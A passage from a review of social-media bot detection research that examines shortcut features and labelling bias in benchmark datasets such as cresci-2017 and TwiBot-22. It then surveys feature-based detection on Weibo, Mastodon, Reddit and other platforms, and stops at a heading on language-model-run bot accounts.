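While the outside audits of Botometer tested a detector, Hays and colleagues tested the labelled datasets that researchers use to train and judge detectors. They suspected that detectors with nearly perfect published scores do so badly on unfamiliar accounts because the datasets are too easy. They found 58 papers that used at least one of these datasets, 26 of them published since 2020, so a flaw in the data would affect much of the field.

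### One question, 98% accuracy

Hays and colleagues trained decision trees on each of 11 public datasets. They tried every depth from one to four levels and kept the shallowest tree that scored within 2.5% of the best. Such a tree classifies an account using at most four yes/no questions, so a person can see exactly why it classified the account as it did. The team then compared each tree with the best published detector for the same dataset, giving the tree only the kinds of data that the detector had used.

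| Dataset | Levels in tree | Tree: accuracy | Tree: balanced accuracy | Best published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2017 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Midterm elections | 1 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| TwiBot-20 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Honeypot accounts | 2 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| pan-2019 (largely a mixture of older datasets) | 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| cresci-2015 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
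| Accounts reported by Botometer users | 3 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| gilani-17 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| cresci-stock | 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | none found |
| Chao Yang's spammers | 4 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| cresci-rtbust | 4 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

The tree came within five percentage points of the published score on seven of the ten datasets that had one. Two of those seven results are less impressive than they look, because a program that called every account human would already do fairly well on both datasets. Humans make up 91% of the accounts in the dataset with Chao Yang's spammers and 73% of those that Botometer users reported.

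The tree fell furthest short of the published detector on cresci-rtbust. That dataset's creators had found its bots by their suspicious retweet timing, and the published detector uses the gaps between retweets, which Hays's team didn't have. The team suspected that a simple rule based on those gaps would also do much better than the tree.

### Where three of the rules came from

A tree with one level gives only one reason for its verdicts, which makes it possible to ask where that reason came from.

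For cresci-2017, the question was whether an account had used the word "earthquake", and those that had were human. Hays and colleagues looked at some of these accounts and found that they had tweeted about an earthquake and then received an automated reply asking for more information. The replies came from a project that gathered reports of natural disasters on Twitter, and people's answers served as proof that they were human. So the "random" humans in one of the field's most popular datasets were people who had recently tweeted about earthquakes. At least one other single question separated the two groups about as well.

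For TwiBot-20, the question was whether the account had Twitter's verified badge. Shangbin Feng and colleagues built this dataset by starting from well-known users and following the links between accounts, and verified users probably often follow each other. Hired workers then labelled the accounts, and Feng's team discarded those on which the workers disagreed too much. But the team automatically labelled verified accounts human, so it never discarded them for disagreement. The sampling and the automatic labelling both put many verified humans in the data, and the automatic labelling also meant that no verified account could be labelled a bot.

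The honeypot tree relies heavily on an account's creation date. Lee's team started its decoys in December 2009, and very few of the spammers they caught had joined Twitter more than a month before that. Hays and colleagues thought Twitter was suspending spammers quickly, so those still active were mostly new. A cut-off date near the end of 2009 would therefore separate bots from other accounts well in 2010, but it would also put everyone who has joined since on the bots' side.

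Each of these questions separates accounts mainly by how they were collected or labelled, rather than by whether they are automated. A more complex detector can learn the same shortcuts, but its developers are less likely to notice.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

High scores from simple rules could also mean that bots are easy to recognise. In that case, what a classifier learns from some datasets should work on the others. Hays's team checked this with random forests, because shallow trees might be too limited to learn a general pattern. When it trained a forest on one dataset and tested it on another, most results were no better than guessing, much as in the earlier matrix from Yang's team. The forests used only four features, which nearly all the datasets share: the numbers of followers, accounts followed, tweets and lists.

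The team then trained random forests on all but one of the datasets and tested them on the remaining one, as Echeverría and colleagues had done with botnets.

| Dataset left out | Balanced accuracy on the training datasets | Balanced accuracy on the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| gilani-17 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| cresci-rtbust | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| TwiBot-20 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Accounts reported by Botometer users | 0.77 | 0.56 |
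| cresci-stock | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Honeypot accounts | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Chao Yang's spammers | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Midterm elections | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| cresci-2015 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| cresci-2017 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

Guessing would give 0.5. Hays and colleagues attributed the three good results to shared accounts or similar collection methods. Shared accounts convincingly explain the results for the two Cresci datasets. All 3,351 bots in cresci-2015 are bought followers that also appear in cresci-2017, so leaving out cresci-2015 removed none of its bots from the training data. Leaving out cresci-2017 still left about 40% of its bots in the training data, because it shares the bought followers with cresci-2015 and 1,000 spammers with Chao Yang's dataset.

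The explanation is weaker for the midterm accounts. Hays and colleagues suggest that the same research group, Cresci's, collected them, but they came from Botometer's developers. The accounts may be easy to classify, since one question was enough for 0.97 accuracy.

The forest's score of 0.62 on Chao Yang's spammers is also misleading, because its overall accuracy was only 0.32. Together, the two figures imply that it caught about 99% of the bots but flagged three-quarters of the humans. The high recall isn't surprising, because the same spammers were in the training data as part of cresci-2017. On gilani-17, by contrast, the forest missed nearly nine-tenths of the bots.

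A full detector would probably do better, because these forests use so few features. Still, the forests did much worse on other datasets than on held-out accounts from their training datasets, where they reached 0.71 to 0.83.

### Telling the datasets apart

Botometer version 4 trains a separate forest for each kind of bot to handle such differences. This works best if bots of the same kind, such as spammers, are similar across datasets. Hays and colleagues tested for this similarity by training shallow trees to predict which dataset an account came from, using only accounts of the same kind.

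| Kind of account | Datasets | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spammers | 7 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Bought followers | 2 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Other bots | 3 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Humans | 6 | 0.43 | 0.17 |

The tree for bought followers needed only one question. Among the spammers, the accounts that had retweeted the candidate in Rome wrote in Italian, and most of those that advertised pornography had liked a few tweets, unlike the other spammers. A forest trained on spammers therefore learns to recognize accounts from seven particular collections, and an eighth collection might differ from them. Hays and colleagues concluded that adding more datasets of the same sort was unlikely to help much.

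### The reply

Stefano Cresci's group had helped create four of the 11 datasets. In 2023 it published a reply to an early version of the paper, and Hays's team took account of some of its criticisms in the final version.

Cresci and colleagues called the trees "a textbook example of information leakage", which means training a classifier on information that it wouldn't have in real use. They wrote that Hays's team had known which keyword the collectors used and had given it to the tree. According to the final version of the paper, the tree could split on any word in the tweets, and Hays's team discovered where "earthquake" came from only after training. So the leak was already in the dataset, and any detector that reads the tweets could use it.

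Cresci and colleagues also replied that it was unfair to compare a tree tailored to one dataset with a general detector. But the published detectors had also been trained on the datasets that supplied their scores, so the comparison is fair as a test of how much can be concluded from those scores. Cresci and colleagues are right that the trees would be terrible at finding real bots, though Hays's team said they weren't offering them for that purpose. Cresci and colleagues thought it safe to assume that the published detectors would generalise better than the trees. They didn't test this, and the neural network with the near-perfect score on cresci-2017 is by Kudugunta and Ferrara, whose profile-based detector did badly on unfamiliar data in Torusdağ's comparison.

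Cresci's group correctly pointed out in its reply that Hays's team had named the wrong disaster project as the source of the earthquake accounts, and the final version has the right name. The group added that its 2017 paper had already mentioned the project. That answers any suggestion that it hid the source, but people who tweet about earthquakes are still not a random sample.

Another objection was that Hays's team tested only supervised methods, which learn from labels, but criticised bot detection in general. This is fair, because the results don't show how well an unsupervised method such as digital DNA would work on new bots. But researchers also use these datasets to evaluate unsupervised methods, and a test set with unusual human accounts can make any method look better or worse than it is.

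Cresci and colleagues also thought the data were too old to be informative, since the datasets dated from 2011 to 2020 and many of the accounts were older still. The data's age is a good reason not to draw conclusions about today's bots, but it isn't a good defence of the detectors, because researchers were still reporting scores on the same datasets. Cresci and colleagues mentioned that newer and more comprehensive data existed, but the source they cited seems to be the TwiBot-20 paper, and TwiBot-20 was one of the 11 datasets.

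The reply is right that the poor generalisation was already known. Echeverría's and Yang's teams had both measured it, and Cresci's group had warned about it for years. The reply objected especially to the way the early version of the Hays paper portrayed bot detection as an apparent success. The final version states that researchers in the field don't consider the problem solved, and presents the cross-dataset tests as building on earlier work. Hays's team added an explanation for the poor generalisation, with particular questions that anyone can trace back to particular collection methods.

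The most important disagreement is about whether better datasets are possible. Cresci and colleagues argued that the datasets are peculiar because bots within a botnet are similar, not because the collectors were at fault, and that hidden botnets make it nearly impossible to collect a representative sample.

This is convincing for bots, but much of the evidence is about humans. The earthquake rule and the badge rule both come from how researchers chose or labelled the human accounts. Differences between botnets also can't explain why a shallow tree could often classify human accounts by dataset. A random sample of people is difficult to label, but no adversary is hiding them. So researchers could have avoided some of these problems even if a representative sample of bots is impossible.

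Both sides accept that supervised detectors depend heavily on their training data, that they often fail on unfamiliar bots, and that the existing datasets have peculiarities unrelated to automation. Botometer's developers, Yang and colleagues, also blame poor generalisation largely on the scarcity of representative datasets. Hays's team recommended documenting how each dataset was made, training a simple tree alongside any complex detector, and asking platforms for reliable labels. Cresci's group thought that better datasets were a sensible aim in theory but would bring little practical benefit.

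### How TwiBot-22 got its accounts and labels

By then, Feng, Tan and colleagues (2022) had published *TwiBot-22*, a much larger dataset of one million Twitter accounts, of which they labelled 139,943 as bots. TwiBot-20 had fewer than 12,000 labelled accounts. The new dataset also records who follows whom, who retweeted what, and 12 other kinds of link, so researchers can test detectors that use these links.

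Feng's team started from the account of NeurIPS, a conference on machine learning. It downloaded up to 1,000 of the account's followers and 1,000 of the accounts it followed, added six of them to the dataset, picked another account from the dataset at random, and repeated the process. To get a varied collection, the team didn't choose the six purely at random. Each time, it picked one property, such as the number of followers, and one of two rules. The first rule took accounts with the highest values, the lowest values and random values in between. The second made an account more likely to be chosen the more it differed from the current one:

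p(x) ∝ |u − x|

where u is the current account's value and x is the other account's. Suppose the current account has 100 followers and three of its contacts have 150, 600 and 10,100. The differences are 50, 500 and 10,000, so the third contact has a 95% chance of being chosen and the first has less than 1%. This makes the dataset varied, but it also fills it with unusual accounts, so the 14% labelled as bots isn't an estimate of how common bots were on Twitter.

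People couldn't label a million accounts by hand. Feng and colleagues used a method called weak supervision, which combines many unreliable labels into one:

1. Researchers from the team's own group judged 1,000 random accounts, with five people judging each account and the majority deciding.
2. The team trained seven classifiers on 800 of these accounts. It also wrote eight simple rules, which used spam keywords and the verified badge, among other things.
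3. The classifiers labelled the million accounts, and the team threw out the 40% of each classifier's verdicts that were least certain.
4. A program called Snorkel estimated how far to trust each rule and classifier, and combined their verdicts.
5. The team trained one more classifier on the combined labels, and its output became the final labels.

The final labels were correct for 90.5% of the 200 expert-judged accounts that Feng and colleagues had kept for testing. They compared this with 80% for TwiBot-20, and *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) repeats that the new labels are 10.5% more accurate.

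This comparison is misleading because the two datasets have very different shares of bots. Most of the results that Feng's team published for the 1,000 expert-judged accounts imply that about 11% of them were bots. Labelling every account human would therefore be right about 89% of the time, almost as often as the final labels were. In TwiBot-20, where 56% of the labelled accounts are bots, giving every account the same label would be right at most 56% of the time. Six researchers who judged 500 accounts from each dataset agreed more with the labels in TwiBot-22, but agreement is also easier when most accounts are obviously human.

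### Features, text and graphs

Feng and colleagues ran 35 detectors on TwiBot-22 and eight older datasets. Some detectors used account features, some used the text of tweets and profiles, and some also used the network.

Most of the best network-based detectors were graph neural networks. These start with a list of numbers for each account and repeatedly mix in the numbers of the accounts it is linked to. In a simplified version, each account has one number, and a high value means "bot". The new value might be half the account's own value plus half the average of its neighbours' values. An account at 0.3 looks human on its own, but if its neighbours average 0.9, it moves to 0.6 and becomes suspicious. If it instead mostly followed real people, with an average of 0.1, it would move to 0.2 and look even more human.

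A real network does this with many numbers at once and learns how much weight to give each. Hirwa, Dahunsi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Fake Profile Detection Through Multimodal Learning and Research-Guided Feature Integration*, write one step of a common version, the relational graph convolutional network (R-GCN), as

h′ᵢ = W₀hᵢ + Σᵣ Σⱼ (1/cᵢᵣ) Wᵣhⱼ

Here hᵢ is the list of numbers for account i, and j runs over the accounts connected to i by links of type r, such as "follows" or "is followed by". Dividing by cᵢᵣ, usually the number of those accounts, turns the sum into an average. Training sets the weights W₀ and Wᵣ.

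Graph detectors still need account features. According to *ValueGraph* (2026), the graph detector BotRGCN starts from numerical and categorical properties of the profile, along with the tweets and the profile description.

The table shows the accuracy of some of the detectors. SGBot is the random forest with 20 profile features that Yang's team designed, and RoBERTa is a language model applied to the text. The last six are graph neural networks.

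| Detector | Data used | TwiBot-20 | TwiBot-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGBot | Profile features | 81.6% | 75.1% |
| Varol's features | Features and text | 78.7% | 73.9% |
| Lee's honeypot features | Features and text | 77.4% | 76.3% |
| RoBERTa | Text | 75.5% | 72.1% |
| GCN | Features, text and graph | 77.5% | 78.4% |
| GAT | Features, text and graph | 83.3% | 79.5% |
| BotRGCN | Features, text and graph | 85.8% | 79.7% |
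| RGT | Features, text and graph | 86.6% | 76.5% |
| SimpleHGN | Features, text and graph | 86.7% | 76.7% |
| HGT | Features, text and graph | 86.9% | 74.9% |

Feng and colleagues concluded that graph-based detectors are generally better. On TwiBot-20, the best of them beat SGBot by about five points. But SGBot, with its 20 features, did no better than Hays and colleagues' single question about the verified badge. Much of every detector's score on TwiBot-20 could therefore come from the badge.

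On TwiBot-22, the detector NameBot labeled almost no accounts as bots and still classified 70.6% of the test accounts correctly. About 29% of the test accounts must therefore be bots, twice the share in the whole dataset, although the TwiBot-22 paper describes the split as random. SGBot's accuracy of 75.1% is less than five points higher than a detector would get by labeling every account human. If 29% of the test accounts are bots, the published accuracy and F1 imply that SGBot caught about a quarter of them and BotRGCN nearly half, with similar precision. When Feng's team removed the graph from BotRGCN, its accuracy fell from 79.7% to 75.4%, almost the same as SGBot's.

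The labels may have contributed to this apparent advantage for graphs. Three of the seven classifiers that produced them were graph neural networks: a GCN, a GAT and an R-GCN, the type on which BotRGCN is based. GCN, GAT and BotRGCN are also the three most accurate detectors on TwiBot-22. RGT, SimpleHGN and HGT, which had no part in the labelling, did about as well as Lee's old honeypot features. On TwiBot-20, which people labelled, these three beat the other graph networks. The simplest explanation is that a detector scores well on TwiBot-22 partly by making the same decisions as a similar program that helped to label it. Feature-based detectors may benefit too, since a random forest was among the seven, but apparently not as much.

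The 1,000 expert-judged accounts provide a partial check. On these, SGBot had higher accuracy than BotRGCN (91.9% against 88.7%) but lower F1 (0.47 against 0.66), so BotRGCN may really be better at finding bots. However, the two detectors' published precision and recall imply different shares of bots in what should be the same accounts, so at least one set of figures is doubtful.

Botometer was one of the few detectors in the comparison that Feng's team didn't train on each dataset, so its results are closer to a cross-dataset test. Its accuracy was 53.1% on TwiBot-20 and 49.9% on TwiBot-22. If it scored the same test accounts as the other detectors, it flagged about 64% of the bots and 56% of the humans in TwiBot-22.

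Feng and colleagues also trained detectors on one community within TwiBot-22 and tested them on others. BotRGCN had the best average, but GAT did worse than the random forest from Echeverría's study, even though GAT was 3.8 points more accurate on the whole dataset. Using the graph therefore doesn't by itself guarantee better generalisation, even between communities labelled by the same process.

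### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Most newer papers change the sample or the measure, so it's hard to say how much detectors' performance on TwiBot-22 has improved. Hirwa and colleagues, for example, drew 30,000 accounts with equal numbers of bots and humans, then kept only those with complete profile data and a downloadable picture.

| Data used | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Profile numbers | 0.716 | 0.756 |
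| Profile numbers and text | 0.706 | 0.751 |
| Profile numbers and picture | 0.719 | 0.757 |
| All three | 0.720 | 0.756 |
| All three and graph (R-GCN) | 0.691 | 0.739 |

Text and pictures added almost nothing. Adapting the language and image models to bot detection might have helped, but the team didn't do this. Sampling 30,000 accounts from a million also removed most of the links between them, which put the graph network at a disadvantage.

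Hirwa's team points out that its F1 of about 0.72 is higher than BotRGCN's 0.575, but warns that the samples differ. The measures also differ, because the 0.72 is a weighted average of the F1 for bots (about 0.78) and the F1 for humans (about 0.60), while BotRGCN's 0.575 is for bots alone. The weighting implies that about two-thirds of the test accounts were bots, in which case calling every account a bot would have been nearly as accurate as the classifier. The classifier's AUC of 0.756 doesn't depend on the share of bots, and is probably the best guide to how well the profile numbers separate bots from humans.

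Other teams have concentrated on the graph. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HW-GNN*, addressed bots that connect with real people. Their detector measures how often links join two accounts with the same label and adjusts what it looks for accordingly. They report an average F1 improvement of 4.3% over earlier detectors across five datasets.

Ran, Xiao and Xu (2025), in *Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model*, counted small patterns of links around each account, such as being followed by two bots. They also worked out the highest AUC that any one pattern could achieve. If the pattern occurs around a share p₁ of bots and p₂ of humans, then

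highest AUC = ½ + (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)/2

because accounts without the pattern all get the same value, and a tie counts as half. A pattern found around 30% of bots and 10% of humans can't do better than 0.685. This matters for TwiBot-22, which records fewer than four follow links per account, so many patterns will be missing. The method also needs to know which neighbours are bots, and someone studying a new community wouldn't have those labels. Ran's team tested it only on connected accounts, with equal numbers of bots and humans, so its scores aren't comparable with those of Feng and colleagues.

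Some graphs contain no social links. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAHG*, tested their detector on three datasets, two of which didn't record connections between accounts. For those two, they linked accounts with similar features. A graph network may still make good use of such links, but the links add no information about a bot's social connections.

Qian, Zhao and Niu (2026), in *CSC*, argue that a more complex graph component isn't the most reliable way to improve a detector. They train separate classifiers on the graph, the profile, the text and other behaviour. They convert each classifier's scores into comparable probabilities before combining them, and choose the threshold that gives the best F1 on a separate set of accounts. When they replaced the text of some bots with text from similar humans, the text classifier got much worse, but the graph classifier and the combined prediction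 stayed stable.

### Whether the criticism applies to TwiBot-22

The badge rule that worked on TwiBot-20 would be useless on TwiBot-22. Only 95,398 of the million accounts in TwiBot-22 are verified, so the rule would flag about 905,000 accounts, of which at most 140,000 are labelled bots. The badge also had little influence on the labels, since fewer than 0.5% of the labels changed when Feng's team removed the labelling rule about it. So many detectors score modestly on TwiBot-22 that any other single question is unlikely to separate bots from humans almost perfectly, as "earthquake" did in cresci-2017.

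The broader criticism, that scores reflect how the data was labelled, applies at least as strongly to TwiBot-22. Programs much like the ones under test labelled most of its accounts, and no person checked those labels. If a new detector found bots that all seven classifiers had missed, the benchmark would count them as false positives. Feng and colleagues attributed the lower scores on TwiBot-22 to bots getting better at disguising themselves, but labelling mistakes could also lower the scores.

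Older problems persist in newer work. In *Account-history features for social bot detection*, Katyal (2026) trained a random forest on 24 features, such as account age and follower counts, and got an AUC of 0.977 in cross-validation. The dataset has 2,432 accounts, and 46% of the humans are verified, compared with 1% of the bots. The humans also gained an average of 741 followers a day, so the forest may partly have learned to distinguish celebrities from other accounts. Hirwa's team used similar features on TwiBot-22 and got 0.756.

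## Feature-based detection beyond Twitter

BotOrNot's developers chose its six families of features for Twitter, and nearly every study since has used Twitter accounts. To say that feature-based detection works on other platforms can mean two things. The retraining claim is that the same kinds of features still separate bots from people after someone labels accounts on the new platform and trains a new classifier on them. The transfer claim is that a classifier trained on one platform works unchanged on another.

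Applying a detector trained on Twitter to another platform would be more useful than training a new one, because it wouldn't require new labels, but it's also less likely to succeed. Even within Twitter, where all accounts have the same profile fields, Yang and colleagues found that no single training dataset produced a detector that worked well on all the other datasets.

### Renren: data from inside the platform

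The Chinese social network Renren detected fake accounts using click records that outsiders could not see. According to a review by Ferrara and colleagues, these records showed that real users spent more of their time sending messages and looking at other people's photos and videos, while fake accounts spent theirs collecting profiles and making friends. The detector needed only an account's last 100 clicks.

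The detector also used how often an account sent friend requests, how many of those requests were accepted, and how often the account's friends were friends with each other. Fake accounts on Renren tended to work together, so the detector also compared the content and timing of posts across accounts.

Once developers had tuned Renren's detector on labelled accounts, it needed only a fixed set of accounts known to be real and otherwise worked mostly without labels. It treated an account as fake until the account's behaviour suggested otherwise. A random forest trained on known bots treats an account as real unless it resembles those bots, so it tends to miss unfamiliar ones. Ferrara and colleagues thought Renren's approach could catch new tricks, such as spam written inside images to get past text filters. The approach is presumably also more likely to treat unusual people as fake.

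This is limited evidence for the retraining claim. The detector learned from Renren's own users, but Ferrara and colleagues call the results good without giving an accuracy figure, and BotOrNot has no equivalent of the click and friend-request features.

### New labels on Weibo and Mastodon

The best evidence for the retraining claim comes from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. In *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?*, Wan, Luo and colleagues (2024) wanted to find the bots among almost a million accounts that had helped spread true or false posts. To get training data, they collected 100,000 random accounts and paid people to label them, with three people judging each.

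The annotators followed a written guide to recognising Weibo bots, and 300 of 315 passed a test on 20 obvious cases. Agreement between them was moderate (Fleiss' kappa = 0.43), as it was among Varol's volunteers. Fewer than half the accounts were active enough to use, which left 18,132 bots and 30,404 humans.

Wan's team trained several classifiers on 80% of these accounts. Some used seven profile values, including the numbers of followers and posts, whether Weibo had verified the account, and whether its owner had a premium membership. Others used language models to process names, descriptions and posts. The team combined the four classifiers that reached 80% accuracy in a preliminary test. The combination classified 85% of the held-out accounts correctly, compared with the 63% that would have been correct if every account were labeled human.

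Retraining worked on Weibo, at least for accounts from the same collection as the training data. The 85% doesn't measure how well the profile values would do alone, or how well the program would detect a new botnet. A human expert rechecked 50 accounts that the program had labelled bots and 50 that it had labelled human, and agreed with it on 87 of the 100 (kappa = 0.74).

Mastodon is a network of thousands of independent servers whose users can follow each other. Users can mark their own accounts as bots, and Bin Zia, Castro and colleagues (2025) used these declarations as labels in *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse*. They collected 219,577 posts from 50 servers, and 3,371 self-declared bots had written 19% of them. All 50 servers had posts from bots, although 13 had rules against bots.

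For each server, the team trained a language model on 128 labelled posts, a number it considered manageable for a volunteer administrator. The average macro-F1 was 0.69, and it rose to 0.73 when similar servers shared what their models had learned. A classifier that labelled every post human would score about 0.45.

This result supports the retraining claim less strongly than the Weibo result does. The model classifies each post by its text alone, without profile, timing or network features. The team divided posts, not accounts, between training and testing, so the model may have trained on other posts by the same bots it was tested on. The team also counted posts as human if they came from bots whose owners hadn't declared them.

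### The kinds of bot on Reddit

Users of Reddit, a collection of discussion forums, often reply "good bot" or "bad bot" to an automated comment, and two websites have counted these votes. In *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026) selected the 3,389 bots with at least ten votes. They obtained each bot's complete posting history from an archive and computed 33 features, then dropped ten that added little.

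| Group | Features | Kept | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 5 | 3 | gaps between posts, spread of posts over the day |
| Community | 7 | 4 | number of subreddits, share of comments that answer a command |
| Linguistic | 8 | 3 | size of vocabulary, sentiment |
| Semantic | 13 | 13 | shares of posts about gaming, politics or sport |

The temporal and linguistic groups resemble BotOrNot's timing, content and sentiment families. None of the features comes from the profile or from follower counts.

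A clustering program sorted the bots into 18 types. Some have a subject, such as gaming, politics or programming. Others have a job, such as enforcing a subreddit's rules or converting units. The types overlap a good deal, as their silhouette score shows. For one bot, the score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance from the other bots in its own cluster and b is its average distance from those in the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means that the bot clearly belongs where it is, and 0 means that it is on the border. The average was 0.245, roughly what a bot would score if its own cluster were three units away and the next one four. More than half of the 23 features describe subject matter, so it isn't surprising that many of the types are subjects.

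The study includes no human accounts, so it does not test the retraining claim or the transfer claim. The 23 features are also not necessarily the best ones for detecting bots. If every bot replied within ten seconds and no person did, reply time would identify bots perfectly but would be useless for sorting them into types, so a procedure like this one might drop it.

Sun and colleagues also found that the number of active bots peaked during the COVID-19 pandemic and began to fall in early 2022, more than a year before Reddit started charging for access to its data in July 2023. New threads started by bots dropped almost to zero just after the charges began and only partly recovered. The mix of bot types hardly changed. Most types existed by 2016, and none had disappeared by 2026.

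Comments by bots haven't declined if AutoModerator, Reddit's official moderation bot, is included. The team left it out of most of its analyses. AutoModerator has commented more than 600 million times and is now about ten times as active as all the other bots in the study combined.

This count includes only bots that Reddit users recognised and voted on, so the total amount of automation on Reddit could have risen while the count fell. Sun and colleagues warn that covert bots may delete their accounts before they collect ten votes, and that language models may have made bots harder to recognise. Newer bots have also had less time to collect votes, and one of the two websites was active only until 2023.

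### Which features outsiders can compute

A retrained classifier can only use the data a platform makes available. For example, Ng and Carley (2024) point out in *Assembling a Multi-Platform Ensemble Social Bot Detector* that Reddit doesn't reveal who follows a user. The table shows roughly which of BotOrNot's six feature families an outside researcher could compute on each of five platforms.

| Family | Reddit | Weibo | Mastodon | Instagram | Bluesky |
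|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User profile | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Friends | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Network | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Timing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Content | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentiment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The Instagram column describes the accounts Ng and Carley collected, which came without posts. This rules out five feature families, because BotOrNot computes everything except the profile features from posts. On Reddit, researchers can see who replies to whom and could use this in place of retweets and mentions. On Weibo, Wan's team recorded who reposted and commented on particular posts, which covers only some of each account's contacts. On Mastodon, a user's contacts may be spread over many servers, each of which supplies its own data.

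Bluesky is the most open of the five. Posts and follows are public, and anyone can download the registry of accounts. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), researchers downloaded it and counted 66.9 million identities. They could therefore draw a truly random sample of accounts, which researchers could only approximate on Twitter. Moderation services on Bluesky also publish the labels they attach to accounts and posts (*Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky*, 2024), and some of these might be useful for training a classifier. Nobody seems to have published a feature-based bot classifier for Bluesky yet.

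### When the same feature changes its meaning

A feature that can be computed on two platforms may not measure the same thing on both. The ratio of followers to accounts followed is often low for Twitter bots, but it is useless on Renren or Facebook, where both sides must agree to a friendship and the ratio is therefore always 1.

Suppose a bot sends 1,000 friend requests, a person sends 220, and each ends up with 200 friends. An outsider sees the same friend count on both accounts. Only the platform can see that other users accepted 20% of the bot's requests and 91% of the person's. On Twitter, the same bot would visibly follow 1,000 accounts and have perhaps 200 followers, so the ratio partly reveals how many people did not follow it back.

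Timing can also mislead. Many Reddit bots reply only when someone types a command. If people call one at intervals of 38, 215 and 436 minutes, its posts are spaced as irregularly as a person's, so BotOrNot's timing features might miss it. Sun's team measured response times, which helps because a bot that always replies after four seconds can be identified by that constant delay.

The word "bot" in an account's name or description is another example. *BotBuster* (Ng and Carley, 2023), an earlier detector for Twitter and Reddit, immediately labels an account a bot if it finds this word, and immediately labels a verified Twitter account human. One of these two rules applied to 49% of a set of self-declared Twitter bots but only one of 62 political bots, and to 87% of the Reddit sample. A classifier trained on Reddit could therefore do very well there by relying on this word, but miss nearly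 every Twitter bot whose operator wanted to hide that it was a bot.

Telegram, a messaging service, lets operators register bots openly, so finding those bots doesn't require a classifier. According to *TeraGram* (2026), a study of a large collection of Telegram messages, registered bots make up 0.4% of users and write 0.14% of the messages. Automated accounts that pose as people are harder to find, and the study doesn't attempt to count them. *Characterizing and Detecting Propaganda-Spreading Accounts on Telegram* (2024) covers the related problem of detecting accounts that spread propaganda, which need not be automated.

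### Training on several platforms at once

Researchers seem not to have published any test of the transfer claim in which they trained a classifier only on one platform's accounts and measured its accuracy on another's. Existing Twitter detectors often can't run on other platforms. When Ng and Carley tried Botometer and a similar program, BotHunter, on Reddit accounts in 2023, neither returned any scores. Botometer looks accounts up on Twitter, and BotHunter needs a complete set of Twitter data.

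BotBuster avoids this problem by using a separate neural network for each kind of data: user name, display name, description, profile numbers and posts. If a platform lacks one kind, the program combines the results from the others. The Reddit test data consisted of 500 accounts that users had voted "bad bots" and 167 that Ng and Carley had checked and judged to be human. The two researchers trained four versions of BotBuster on Reddit accounts alone, and then on Reddit and Twitter accounts together:

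| How BotBuster handles posts | F1 on Reddit, trained on Reddit | F1 on Reddit, trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| All of an account's posts together | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Together, with measures of style and sentiment | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| One at a time | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| One at a time, with measures of style and sentiment | 0.70 | 0.60 |

This comparison comes closest to a transfer test, because it shows whether Twitter accounts help a program classify Reddit accounts. The Twitter accounts improved the three weaker versions of the program but made the best one worse. Each test used only a tenth of the Reddit sample, or about 67 accounts, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

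The scores are low. Ng and Carley describe their measure as micro-F1 in one place and macro-F1 in another. Labelling every Reddit account a bot would score 0.43 on macro-F1 or 0.75 on micro-F1, which equals accuracy here. The micro-F1 score would be higher than all eight results. These figures are therefore poor evidence for Ng and Carley's suggestion that bots behave similarly on the two platforms.

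Their 2024 detector added Instagram and replaced the neural networks with decision trees and similar methods. It was right about only 36% of the Reddit accounts, which is worse than guessing. It recognised 60% of 1,862 bought Instagram followers, but that sample had no human accounts, so the test can't show how many people it would flag. Both results include accounts from the training data, which should have raised the scores.

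The training data may explain some of this. It contained nearly 80,000 Twitter accounts and fewer than 700 from Reddit, so a classifier could do badly on Reddit with almost no loss of overall accuracy. The most accurate method for profile descriptions, for instance, was 82% accurate overall but recognised none of the Instagram bots. Ng and Carley replaced it with one that was less accurate overall but caught some of them. They also report 100% accuracy for the classifier that used numerical profile data, which is hard to reconcile with the poor combined results and may be due to an error or data leakage.

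Ng and Carley then applied the detector to posts about voter fraud from the week after the 2020 US election began. It labelled 35% of the Reddit users and 29% of the Twitter users as bots, and they concluded that bots' discussion of the election was concentrated on Reddit. The detector can't support that comparison, because it was wrong about most of its labelled Reddit accounts.

Qiao and colleagues describe each profile in words, which is a more promising way to handle missing data. Their program fills any gap with a word such as "unknown", so the same model could read accounts from platforms with different fields. They say detectors fail on new data partly because platforms differ, but all 15 of their datasets come from Twitter.

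## Accounts run by language models, and detection after Twitter closed its data

Most bots in the labelled datasets filled in templates, copied other people's posts or mainly retweeted. An operator can now have a large language model such as ChatGPT write a new post for every account. Sun and colleagues found that openly automated accounts were already using an older model, GPT-2, to talk to each other on Reddit in 2020 and 2021. The best-documented group of covert accounts was active on Twitter in early 2023.

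### The fox8 botnet

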